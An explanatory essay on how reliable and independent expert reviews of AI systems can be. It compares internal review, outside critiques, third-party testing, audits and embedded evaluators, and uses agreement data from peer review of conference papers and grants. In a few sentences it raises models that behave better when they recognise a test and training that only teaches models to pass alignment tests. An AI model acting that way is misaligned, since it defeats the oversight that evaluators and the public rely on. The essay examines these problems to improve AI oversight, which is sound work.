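# How reliable and independent can expert reviews of AI systems be?

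## What counts as an expert review of an AI system, and what do "reliable" and "independent" mean?

An expert review of an AI system is a judgement by people who know the field about whether the system is safe enough to build, use or release, or whether a company's own account of its safety is accurate. AI companies have come to rely on such reviews. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

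In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report in which it argued that the risk from its models was at a stated level. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and other readers had to judge how much to trust its conclusions.

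How far an expert review of an AI system can be trusted depends on what the reviewers could see, whether other competent reviewers would have reached the same verdict, and whether the reviewers had any reason to prefer that verdict.

### Five kinds of review

Most safety review is internal, meaning that staff of the company that builds or deploys the system do it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual process. A company team tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the team adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These staff know the system best, so they can draw the widest conclusion, that it is all right to go ahead. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and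 colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld its bad results.

In an outside critique, reviewers check whether the evidence in a company's written case supports its conclusion. They see only what the company chose to include in the document, and may never use the model themselves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". A critique like this can identify flaws in an argument, but it can't show that the conclusion is false. For example, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Reviewers who only read a test's design also won't catch mistakes in how the test was run, as the Frontier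 Model Forum concedes.

In third-party testing, people who work for neither the developer nor the customer test the model themselves. They may rerun the company's tests to check the results, or attack the model with their own methods. If they get the model to do something dangerous, they have shown that it can. If they fail, the model may be incapable of it, or they may have had too little time. Testers have also usually received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow, because a model can do serious harm inside the company long before the public gets it, and much of the risk depends on the monitoring and procedures around the model, which someone testing only the model never sees. The argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but Apollo has an interest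 here, since it tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and wants the embedded work that it recommends.

Unlike the other kinds of review, an audit needs a standard. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. An auditor with a standard and that access can say whether the company meets the standard, with a stated degree of confidence. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, the upper two of which are not yet feasible. It is doubtful that anyone can do this today for the gravest risks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify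 or disprove. Cotra thinks outsiders should for now do something closer to ordinary science, forming hypotheses about the risk, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such a person could observe a model's training, follow decisions about the model, talk to staff and check that the company is keeping its safety commitments. An embedded evaluator can therefore reach conclusions about the organisation as well as the model. But the term is already used for arrangements with much less access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week stay with access to a handful of models and selected internal tests,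 and says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may learn less than the evaluators do.

These kinds of review overlap in practice. METR's verdict on the August report critiqued a document, but METR also had extensive access to other private data, which makes its verdict more useful than a critique based on the document alone.

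Loose use of the word "audit" has already caused confusion. After METR did early work with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, people took it for an auditor with official oversight of the companies, and it posted a correction: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release. METR's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. GPT-4's testers, then part of the Alignment Research Center, could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems.

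The non-disclosure agreement matters most to outside readers. A reviewer's silence is some evidence that nothing alarming turned up, but only if the reviewer was free to raise the alarm. Someone who heard that METR had "audited" GPT-4, and then heard no warning, had no reason to be reassured by the silence, because METR had signed that freedom away.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated or parallel reviews of the same thing give the same result. Validity is how closely a review's result matches the truth it is meant to find. Two reviewers who approve every system always agree, but their approval gives no information about the systems.

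Reviewers miss the truth in two ways. Random error is scatter: one reviewer is tired, another happens to try the prompt that breaks the model. Shared bias pushes all of them in the same direction, for instance because they all read the same incomplete report, or because the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better for everyone. The difference decides whether it helps to add reviewers. If each reviewer's random error is separate from the others', the expected squared error of a panel's average score is

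(shared bias)² + (variance of one reviewer's random error) ÷ (number of reviewers)

Suppose reviewers score a system's risk out of ten, and their scores average one point too low, with a standard deviation of two points. One reviewer's score has an expected squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging four reviewers' scores reduces this to 2, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.04. A second panel of a hundred would produce almost the same average as the first, and both would be about a point too low.

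For scores on a scale, the usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the things reviewed, not between reviewers. In its common form for judging whether reviewers give the same score,

ICC = variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + variance between reviewers + leftover variance)

Variance between reviewers reflects how much harsher some are than others. The leftover variance covers everything else, such as one reviewer's dislike of a particular system. If the variance is 4 between systems, 2 between reviewers and 2 left over, the ICC is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5, and half of the variation in scores has nothing to do with which system is better. Some researchers leave out the variance between reviewers, which raises the ICC to 0.67 in this example. That is fair when the scores are only used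 for ranking, but it overstates the reviewers' reliability when a model must reach a fixed score to be released, because a harsh reviewer and a lenient one will then reach different decisions. The ICC also depends on which systems are reviewed. If the same reviewers score equally well on a batch of very similar systems, with a variance of only 1 between them, the ICC including all three variances drops to 0.2.

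For yes-or-no verdicts the usual measure is kappa, agreement between reviewers beyond what chance alone would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree perfectly. The correction for chance matters a lot in safety review, because reviewers probably approve most of what they see. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 systems and each approves 90. If they each picked those 90 at random, they would both approve about 81% of the systems (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject about 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on about 82% without having looked at any. If they actually agree on 88 systems, kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

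With those figures, both reviewers approve 84 systems, both reject 4, and they split on the other 12. Each reviewer therefore passes six of the ten systems that the other thinks unsafe. Nearly all of their agreement is about systems that worried neither of them, and a company whose system was rejected by one reviewer would have a fair chance of getting it approved by the other.

Kappa depends on the approval rate, even when raw agreement stays the same. If the two reviewers had each approved half of the systems and still agreed on 88, kappa would have been 0.76. A kappa from a field where most things pass can't be compared directly with one from a field where most things fail. Raw agreement, kappa and the approval rate are best read together.

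### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors distinguish independence in fact, which is being free of influence, from independence in appearance, which is having no ties that would make an outsider suspect influence. The two don't always occur together, since a close friend of the developers may still criticize their work harshly, and a reviewer with no ties may be swayed by a persuasive engineer. Because nobody can directly observe whether a reviewer is free of influence, rules mostly address appearance by listing conflicts of interest, which are ties of money, career, friendship or belief that give a reviewer a reason to prefer one result.

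Money, friendship and belief have all raised doubts about the independence of AI evaluators. Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator include holding no equity in the company it assesses and not depending on that company financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Friendship is harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict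 of interest. Critics have also attacked some evaluators for their closeness to the effective altruism movement, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.

None of these ties proves that a verdict is wrong, and a reviewer with no ties can still err in the same direction as the others if they all work from evidence the company picked.

### Why the evidence comes from journals, grants and accountants

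Measuring reliability requires many cases in which several people review the same thing. AI safety review has barely begun to produce such cases. METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but nobody can compute a useful ICC from several reviews by one organisation. Scientific journals and research funders routinely collect two or more opinions on each paper or proposal, and researchers have been able to send the same work out for review again and compare the results. Financial auditing offers better evidence on the effects of money and familiarity, because the client usually pays the auditor and because governments have changed the rules on who may audit whom and for how long. These fields are about the closest match to AI review that exists, since in all of them experts judge complicated work that somebody badly wants approved, but the comparison fails in four ways.

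AI has few qualified reviewers, so one who is distrusted is harder to replace than a journal referee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named four organisations. One of them, METR, had started similar work inside Anthropic a month before. Reviewers from such a small pool are more likely to share training, assumptions and friends, and therefore biases.

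There is also no settled way to check whether a review of an AI system is correct. Errors missed by a financial audit or a scientific peer review may come to light later, when the company has to correct its books or other scientists fail to repeat the result. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the alignment tests companies report. A year without a catastrophe doesn't show that a reviewer who called the risk low was right, because even a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe that year would usually not lead to one. Researchers can measure whether reviewers agree long before they can measure whether those reviewers are correct, and people will be tempted to treat agreement as proof of correctness.

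AI developers control the evidence used to review their systems. In peer review, authors also choose what goes into a manuscript, but they have no say over the referee's report. Brundage and colleagues describe how AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on private information. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

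Finally, AI systems change after they are reviewed, unlike a published paper or a past year's accounts. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. These changes also make reliability harder to measure. If two reviews a few months apart disagree, the reviewers may have judged differently or the system may have changed.

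More time probably gives some reviews of AI systems an advantage over journal peer review. A journal referee typically spends some hours on a paper, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI. With that much time, reviewers may disagree less than hurried referees do.

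## How often do experts disagree about the same work?

The most direct way to measure disagreement is to give the same work to two groups of reviewers who can't see each other's judgements. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has done this twice. Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which reject most submissions. Reviewers score each paper, and an area chair weighs the scores and recommends a decision.

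### Two committees, one set of papers

In 2014 the conference's chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees decide on each. Four papers dropped out along the way. Lawrence, in *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, gives the decisions on the other 166:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
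| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Cortes had forecast 25% and Lawrence 20%.

The committees disagreed on 26% of the papers, compared with about 39% if they had chosen at random. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers (25.9%) and Committee 2 accepted 44 (26.5%). If each had picked that many at random, both would have accepted about 6.9% of the papers (0.259 × 0.265) and both would have rejected about 54.5% (0.741 × 0.735), for a total agreement of about 61%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) ÷ (1 − 0.613), or 0.33, meaning that reviewing the papers removed about a third of the disagreement expected by chance.

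Authors noticed that the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. Rejections were much more consistent, since the other committee would have accepted only about one in six rejected papers. Both rates come from the same 43 split decisions, but these make up a larger share of the accepted papers because far fewer papers were accepted than rejected. Lawrence points out that any highly selective conference will have this problem, even if its decisions are only slightly inconsistent. In a safety review that approves most systems, rejections are less consistent than approvals.

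The uncertainty is large because the sample was only 166 papers. Lawrence estimated that a fresh committee would have kept between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers. The area chairs also knew which papers were duplicates and may have been a little kinder to them.

The 2021 repeat was about five times bigger and fixed that last flaw. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report giving a random tenth of the submissions twice the usual number of reviewers. They divided these reviewers at random into two groups under different area chairs and told neither group about the experiment. The two committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers that ended up with two sets of reviews, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% expected by chance (a kappa of about 0.34). Again, the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted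 papers (50.6%). Consistency had hardly changed since 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

The committees agreed much less about which papers were the best. They recommended 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special attention, and agreed on three. If the conference had accepted only papers of that rank, the committees would have disagreed on just 5.8% of all submissions, but 89% of the accepted list would have changed with the other committee. That is only 8% better than picking at random. The committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

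The experiment also included something close to a safety review, in which reviewers could flag a paper for possible ethical problems and send it to specialist ethics reviewers. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on 96% of all 882 papers, but kappa was only about 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers being unsure what to flag. Reviewers looking for rare dangers without a clear threshold can evidently agree on almost every case and still miss most of what the others find.

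The committees may have looked more inconsistent than they were because authors knew they had two sets of reviewers to answer, and some put their effort into the copy with the better scores. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, a blog post by Beygelzimer and colleagues, reports 50 pairs in which authors commented only on the higher-scoring copy.

### Is agreement falling?

Experiments like these are expensive, and nobody has run one at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. But ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores, so researchers have used them to try to estimate what a second committee would have decided.

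*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two committees with as many reviewers as ICLR used each year would reach opposite decisions on 20–25% of papers. The estimate is based on 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. Huang used one statistical model to separate variation in scores due to the papers from variation due to the reviewers, and a second to learn from past decisions how scores turn into acceptances. Huang then simulated two committees for every paper and counted how often they disagreed.

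Huang checked the method against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, with mixed results. After excluding 118 of the 882 papers, which were withdrawn before a decision and so could not produce a split, the experiment had 203 splits among 764 papers, or 26.6%. With three simulated reviewers per paper, the method gave 24.0%, a gap that could be due to chance. With four, it gave 21.9%, which is too low. NeurIPS probably used about four, so the second result is more relevant, and the method probably makes reviewers look more consistent than they are. One likely reason is that the public scores date from after reviewers had seen each other's opinions, so the model treats any resulting convergence as real agreement about the paper. Another is that the simulation leaves out unpredictability in the area chair's decisions, and adding some raised the estimate to 25.7%. The check is also worse at detecting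 too much reviewer noise than too little. A version of the model with reviewers about twice as noisy passed, while one with much more reliable reviewers failed badly. Huang's figures are therefore better read as a minimum level of disagreement than as a best estimate.

Huang finds no robust trend in disagreement over time. If every simulated paper gets two reviewers, disagreement rises by about 0.6 percentage points a year. About two-thirds of that rise comes from a growing number of authors withdrawing their papers after seeing bad scores, which removes the easy rejections that any two committees would agree on. With the number of reviewers that ICLR used, the increase is too small to distinguish from zero.

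Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, analyzed the scores that reviewers gave before any discussion. In their model, the correlation between two reviewers' opinions of the same paper fell every year, from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, while the number of papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. When they simulated each conference twice, 56% of the papers accepted in the first run were also accepted in the second for 2023, and 47% for 2027. A paper in the best tenth had a one-in-eight chance of rejection in 2023 and a one-in-four chance in 2027. Because nobody knows a paper's true quality, "best" refers to the average opinion that many reviewers would have of it.

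Reviewers became less able to tell papers apart between 2023 and 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, because more papers were bunched around the borderline. The variance between papers fell by about a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, while the variance among scores for the same paper fell only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The ICC, the share of variation that comes from the papers, therefore dropped from 0.73 ÷ 3.00, or 0.24, to 0.49 ÷ 2.54, or 0.19. Because scores for the same paper moved slightly closer together, they don't support blaming the drop on overworked, careless reviewers. Arbuzov and colleagues can't say whether the papers really became more alike or reviewers became reluctant to give top marks.

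In 2027 the conference also switched to a coarser, four-level scale, and papers had about three reviews instead of four. In the model, these two changes harmed that year's accepted list far more than the extra noise did.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Huang found no trend in agreement on final scores up to 2025, and Arbuzov and colleagues find the same for those scores. The decline they report is in agreement between reviewers' first opinions. First opinions are better evidence of how far experts agree when they judge independently, so agreement at ICLR has probably fallen. The size of the fall is less certain because the scores for 2026 and 2027 come from snapshots taken at different stages of the process.

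### Single reviewers at journals

Most research on journals compares individual reviewers, not whole committees, and one reviewer is less reliable than an average of several. The standard conversion, the Spearman–Brown formula, is

reliability of an average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one reviewer and k is the number of reviewers. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees' average scores for a paper had a correlation of 0.59. Huang works backwards from this to a reliability of about 0.26 for a single reviewer if each committee had four members, or 0.32 if it had three.

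Agreement among journal reviewers looks similar. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC was 0.34, and the average kappa, among studies that reported one, was 0.17. That is half the NeurIPS kappa, but it measures agreement between individual reviewers, while the NeurIPS figure measures agreement between decisions made by groups.

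Even an ICC of 0.34 probably overstates how much reviewers agree. Bornmann and colleagues found that bigger studies reported less agreement, with an expected ICC of 0.40 for 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for 500. They suspect publication bias, in which small studies tend to be published only if they find high agreement. When they gave the large studies most of the weight, the average ICC dropped to 0.23. They found little support for two popular explanations for disagreement. Agreement was no better in the natural sciences than in the social sciences, and hiding the authors' names from reviewers made no detectable difference.

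### Grant reviewers, and the trouble with judging only good proposals

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They collected scores and written critiques from 43 reviewers on 25 real applications and found no agreement in either. The estimated ICC was zero, though the data were compatible with values up to 0.14. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

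The strongest objection is that all 25 applications had won funding. Leaving out weak applications pushes the ICC towards zero even if the reviewers are just as good, an effect called range restriction. The bunching of papers lowered the ICC at ICLR in the same way. Having only two to four reviewers per application makes the problem worse, because the usual methods can then give an estimate of exactly zero when the true value is somewhat higher.

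*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024) describes a reanalysis that used the full range of applications from two sources and found ICCs of 0.61 and 0.64. Those figures are for the average score from all of an application's reviewers. With about three reviewers per application, they imply an ICC of roughly 0.35 for a single reviewer, similar to that for journal reviewers.

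Grant reviewers agree more about weak applications than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, whether or not the reviewers were experts on the topic. Grant review is therefore not arbitrary, but this agreement doesn't help a funder choose among strong applications, which is where most of the difficult choices are. Panels may not solve this problem. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported that different mock panels scoring the same applications agreed no better than chance, with a coefficient of −0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

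Two large sets of real decisions avoid the problem because they include failed applications. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.26 for one reviewer and 0.50 for the average of the two or three reviewers the fund typically used. Single reviewers were most reliable in the humanities (0.32) and least reliable in the biosciences (0.18).

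*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and largest study. It collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed the 89,284 that met its criteria. Depending on the funder, the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of reliability, was 0.18 to 0.29 for one review and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of an application's reviews. The funders used three to five reviewers per application but would need between 8 and 14 for the average to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

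Hesselberg and colleagues also tried to find out what makes reviewers disagree. They registered 15 predictions before analysing the data, and only four came true. They measured disagreement by how far each score fell from the average score for the same application. The average difference was 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 7, which is small in absolute terms.

Surprisingly, specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers did. Perhaps they notice more of the difficult issues on which informed people differ, or perhaps funders send them the hardest applications. Reviewers assigned to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Disagreement also fell by about 12% over ten years. Panels of the same gender or similar age agreed only very slightly more, and neither the amount of money requested nor the share of young reviewers made a clear difference. These are correlations,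 so they don't show that giving reviewers more time would make them agree. But they do suggest that more time is more likely to reduce disagreement than deeper expertise is, which is encouraging for AI reviews that last months.

Almost none of the disagreement came from some reviewers being harsher than others. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted every score for how generous the reviewer usually was, disagreement fell by only 1.5%. Most of it came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications, so a funder can't fix the problem by retraining or removing a few eccentric reviewers.

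The Norwegian data also show that apparent agreement depends on the measure. The Foundation Dam's reviewers gave the closest scores of any funder's, but it had the lowest ICC because its applications all received similar scores. The humanities had the most disagreement in Norway but the highest ICC in Austria. These results are compatible because Austrian humanities proposals also differed more from one another than proposals in other fields did, which raises the ICC.

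The main exception in the literature is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which found very high agreement among reviewers of proposals to a European Union fellowship programme, even before they discussed them. This may be partly because the proposals were generally strong. If reviewers give nearly everything a high score, their scores will be close together whether or not they can tell which proposal is best. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a review of the research, lists this study and one other as finding higher agreement, while several others put a single reviewer's reliability at around 0.2.

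In studies that weren't limited to strong applications, the reliability of one expert's score is usually between 0.2 and 0.35. An AI developer that relies on one reviewer's overall rating should expect a second qualified reviewer to give a noticeably different one, unless safety reviews are much more consistent than every large peer review system researchers have measured.

### Mistakes, and differences that aren't mistakes

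The ICC counts all disagreement between reviewers as noise, and some of it is. The clearest evidence comes from reviewers who score the same work twice. Schmaling and Gallo asked 83 experienced reviewers to score short summaries of invented grant applications, and to score them again two weeks later. Because everyone in a group scored the same summary, the ICC here measures how much of the spread between reviewers lasted. For the overall score of an application with no weaknesses it was 0.61, so about 40% of the spread came from reviewers changing their scores. It was 0.53 and 0.62 for two of the flawed applications, and zero for the third, which had a risky scientific approach. The groups scoring flawed applications had only 26 to 30 people, so no single figure is very reliable, and the first round used both words and numbers while the second used only words. But reviewers' values and expertise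 hardly change in two weeks, so most of this instability is error.

Lasting differences between reviewers don't necessarily reflect good judgment either. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes one of Pier's colleagues, who was surprised that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, but that reviewers differed in how they did it. Two people can find the same faults in a proposal and agree about the science, yet give it a 2 and a 4 because they interpret the scores differently.

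In 2021, the NeurIPS chairs asked area chairs to read the other committee's reviews and explain why the two committees had reached different decisions on the same paper. In 48% of the answers, the area chair said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. The 7% is probably too low, because people rarely admit they were wrong and area chairs gave answers for fewer than half of the split papers.

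The written comments were more useful than the percentages. In some cases the two committees understood the paper in the same way but disagreed about how much its contribution was worth or how serious its limitations were, so neither was necessarily wrong. In others, one committee found a faulty proof, a flawed method or an earlier paper with much the same idea that the other had missed. Averaging the two committees' scores would have been a poor way to correct that kind of mistake, because a faulty proof is still faulty if only one of eight reviewers notices.

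Some researchers treat disagreement among reviewers as healthy. Bornmann and colleagues quote two of them. John Bailar thought that too much agreement meant the reviewers were too similar and some were redundant. Liv Langfeldt argued that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it covers more views of what good research is. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) likewise attributes low agreement among grant reviewers mainly to the many sides of a proposal, not to incompetent reviewers.

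Reviewers sometimes disagree because they have different expertise, and this can be useful. An editor who deliberately picks a statistician and a biologist will get lower agreement than one who picks two statisticians, and probably a better review. But different expertise can't explain why some reviewers changed their own minds within two weeks, and Hesselberg and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate justified disagreement from unjustified. Even justified disagreement is a problem if replacing one set of competent reviewers with another would reverse the decision, because the outcome for the applicant then depends on which reviewers were assigned.

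If two reviewers disagree about whether an AI system can help someone make a biological weapon, at least one of them is wrong, because that is a question of fact. They can also disagree about whether the remaining risk is worth taking without either making a mistake, because that is partly a question of values. A single overall verdict combines both judgments. If reviewers record what they found separately from how much they think it matters, a company can at least tell which kind of disagreement it has.

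## Can disagreement be reduced, and does agreement make reviewers right?

The simplest way to reduce disagreement is to average more reviewers' scores. Averaging k reviewers divides the variance of their individual errors by k but leaves the differences between the things reviewed unchanged. The Spearman–Brown formula uses this to calculate the reliability of the average. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.34, the average for journals, the reliability of three is 0.34 ÷ (0.34 + 0.66 ÷ 3), or 0.61, and that of eight is 0.80. The benefit shrinks quickly, from a gain of 0.27 when going from one reviewer to three to only 0.11 when going from eight to twenty.

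Few review systems use enough reviewers to reach high reliability. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, estimated that a single ICLR reviewer's score in 2025 had a reliability of 0.33, and that the average score from a paper's reviewers, usually about four, had a reliability of 0.66. An NIH working group recommended at least four reviewers per grant application, but Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, calculated that the agency would need substantially more to achieve the precision its scoring system demanded.

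The formula assumes that each new reviewer is similar to the existing ones and makes separate errors. *A standard for test reliability in group research* illustrates the first assumption with ratings of a child's aggressiveness. If the raters are trained students, a researcher can always train more, but if they are the child's parents, no similar raters can be added, so it is pointless to calculate how reliable ten would be. AI safety may be closer to the parents' case, because so few people are qualified to review the most advanced systems.

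The 2014 NeurIPS experiment, which sent the same papers to two committees, suggests that reviewers' errors aren't fully independent either. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed about 6,000 scores from that year's conference. After they corrected for how harsh each reviewer was, about half of the remaining variance came from differences between papers and half from individual opinion, so the reliability of one corrected score was 0.50. If reviewers' errors were independent, the average scores of two three-person committees should have had a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their 0.50, but that figure applies to single reviewers, while the 0.55 applies to committee averages. One plausible reason for the shortfall is that discussing the papers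 brought the scores of reviewers on the same committee closer together.

### When reviewers share an error

Adding reviewers doesn't remove an error that they all share, but it still raises agreement. Suppose each score is the sum of three parts: the system's true quality, with a variance of 1; an error that every reviewer makes about that system, with a variance of 0.5; and an individual error, with a variance of 1.5. The shared error might come from a persuasive company report that makes one system look safer than it is to everyone who reads it. With k reviewers,

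share of the average score that reflects true quality = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 1.5 ÷ k)

agreement between two such panels = (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 1.5 ÷ k)

The second formula counts the shared error as agreement, because both panels make it.

| Reviewers per panel | Agreement between panels | Share that reflects true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
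| No limit | 1.00 | 0.67 |

About a third of the variation in the thirty-person panel's scores is still error, although the panel looks almost perfect if judged by the agreement column alone. Hiring more reviewers of the same kind would hardly reduce that error.

Reviewers with different blind spots help much more. Suppose the panel has two equal groups that rely on separate evidence, so each group's shared error is unrelated to the other's. Averaging the groups halves the variance of the shared error to 0.25. Six reviewers, three from each group, then reach 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.67, the same as an unlimited number from one group would. Two reviewers from different groups would agree less than two from the same group (0.33 instead of 0.50), even though their average would be closer to the truth.

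Low reliability limits validity. The correlation between a score and anything else, including the truth, can't on average exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For a single reviewer with a reliability of 0.34, that limit is 0.58.

Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that the same type of paper doesn't lose out every time. That makes sense for papers, because authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Varied mistakes are less reassuring for AI safety if a company can choose its reviewers, because the company then needs only one mistaken approval for a dangerous system.

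### Training and feedback

The most impressive result for training comes from *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015), which randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch or not watch an 11-minute video about the NIH's nine-point scale. The video explained what each score means and why small differences matter. The professors then scored four one-sentence descriptions of proposals. Those who had seen the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, against 35% for the others, and their ICC was 0.89, against 0.61. Experienced reviewers, who had served on 19 panels on average, benefited as much as novices.

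However, nobody in the trial reviewed a proposal. The four descriptions came word for word from the NIH's definitions of its scores, so each had an official right answer, which the video had just given. Sattler and colleagues acknowledge that this was partly a test of memory and probably a best case. The estimates are also very uncertain because there were only four items. The 95% confidence intervals for the two ICCs were 0.71–0.99 and 0.32–0.96. The trial does show that many experienced reviewers don't know what the numbers on their scale officially mean, which is easy to fix. But it gives little reason to expect that reviewers who know the scale will agree about a real proposal.

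Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, tested feedback to reviewers of real grant applications. They randomly assigned 42 reviewers at Norway's Foundation Dam to two groups. One group received two reports comparing each reviewer's scores with the whole committee's, and the second report came while reviewers could still change their scores. The other group received one report on the committee's scores in general.

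Individual feedback made no detectable difference to agreement on scores. Between 2017 and 2018, the average gap between two reviewers of the same application fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points on a ten-point scale with individual feedback, and from 2.0 to 1.8 with general feedback. In 2018, about half of the pairs in each group were within one point of each other. Agreement about whether an application was eligible improved only in the group given general feedback, from 86% to 93%. The researchers couldn't explain this improvement and suspect it was a fluke. Reviewers liked the individual reports, and 94% of those who answered wanted them again.

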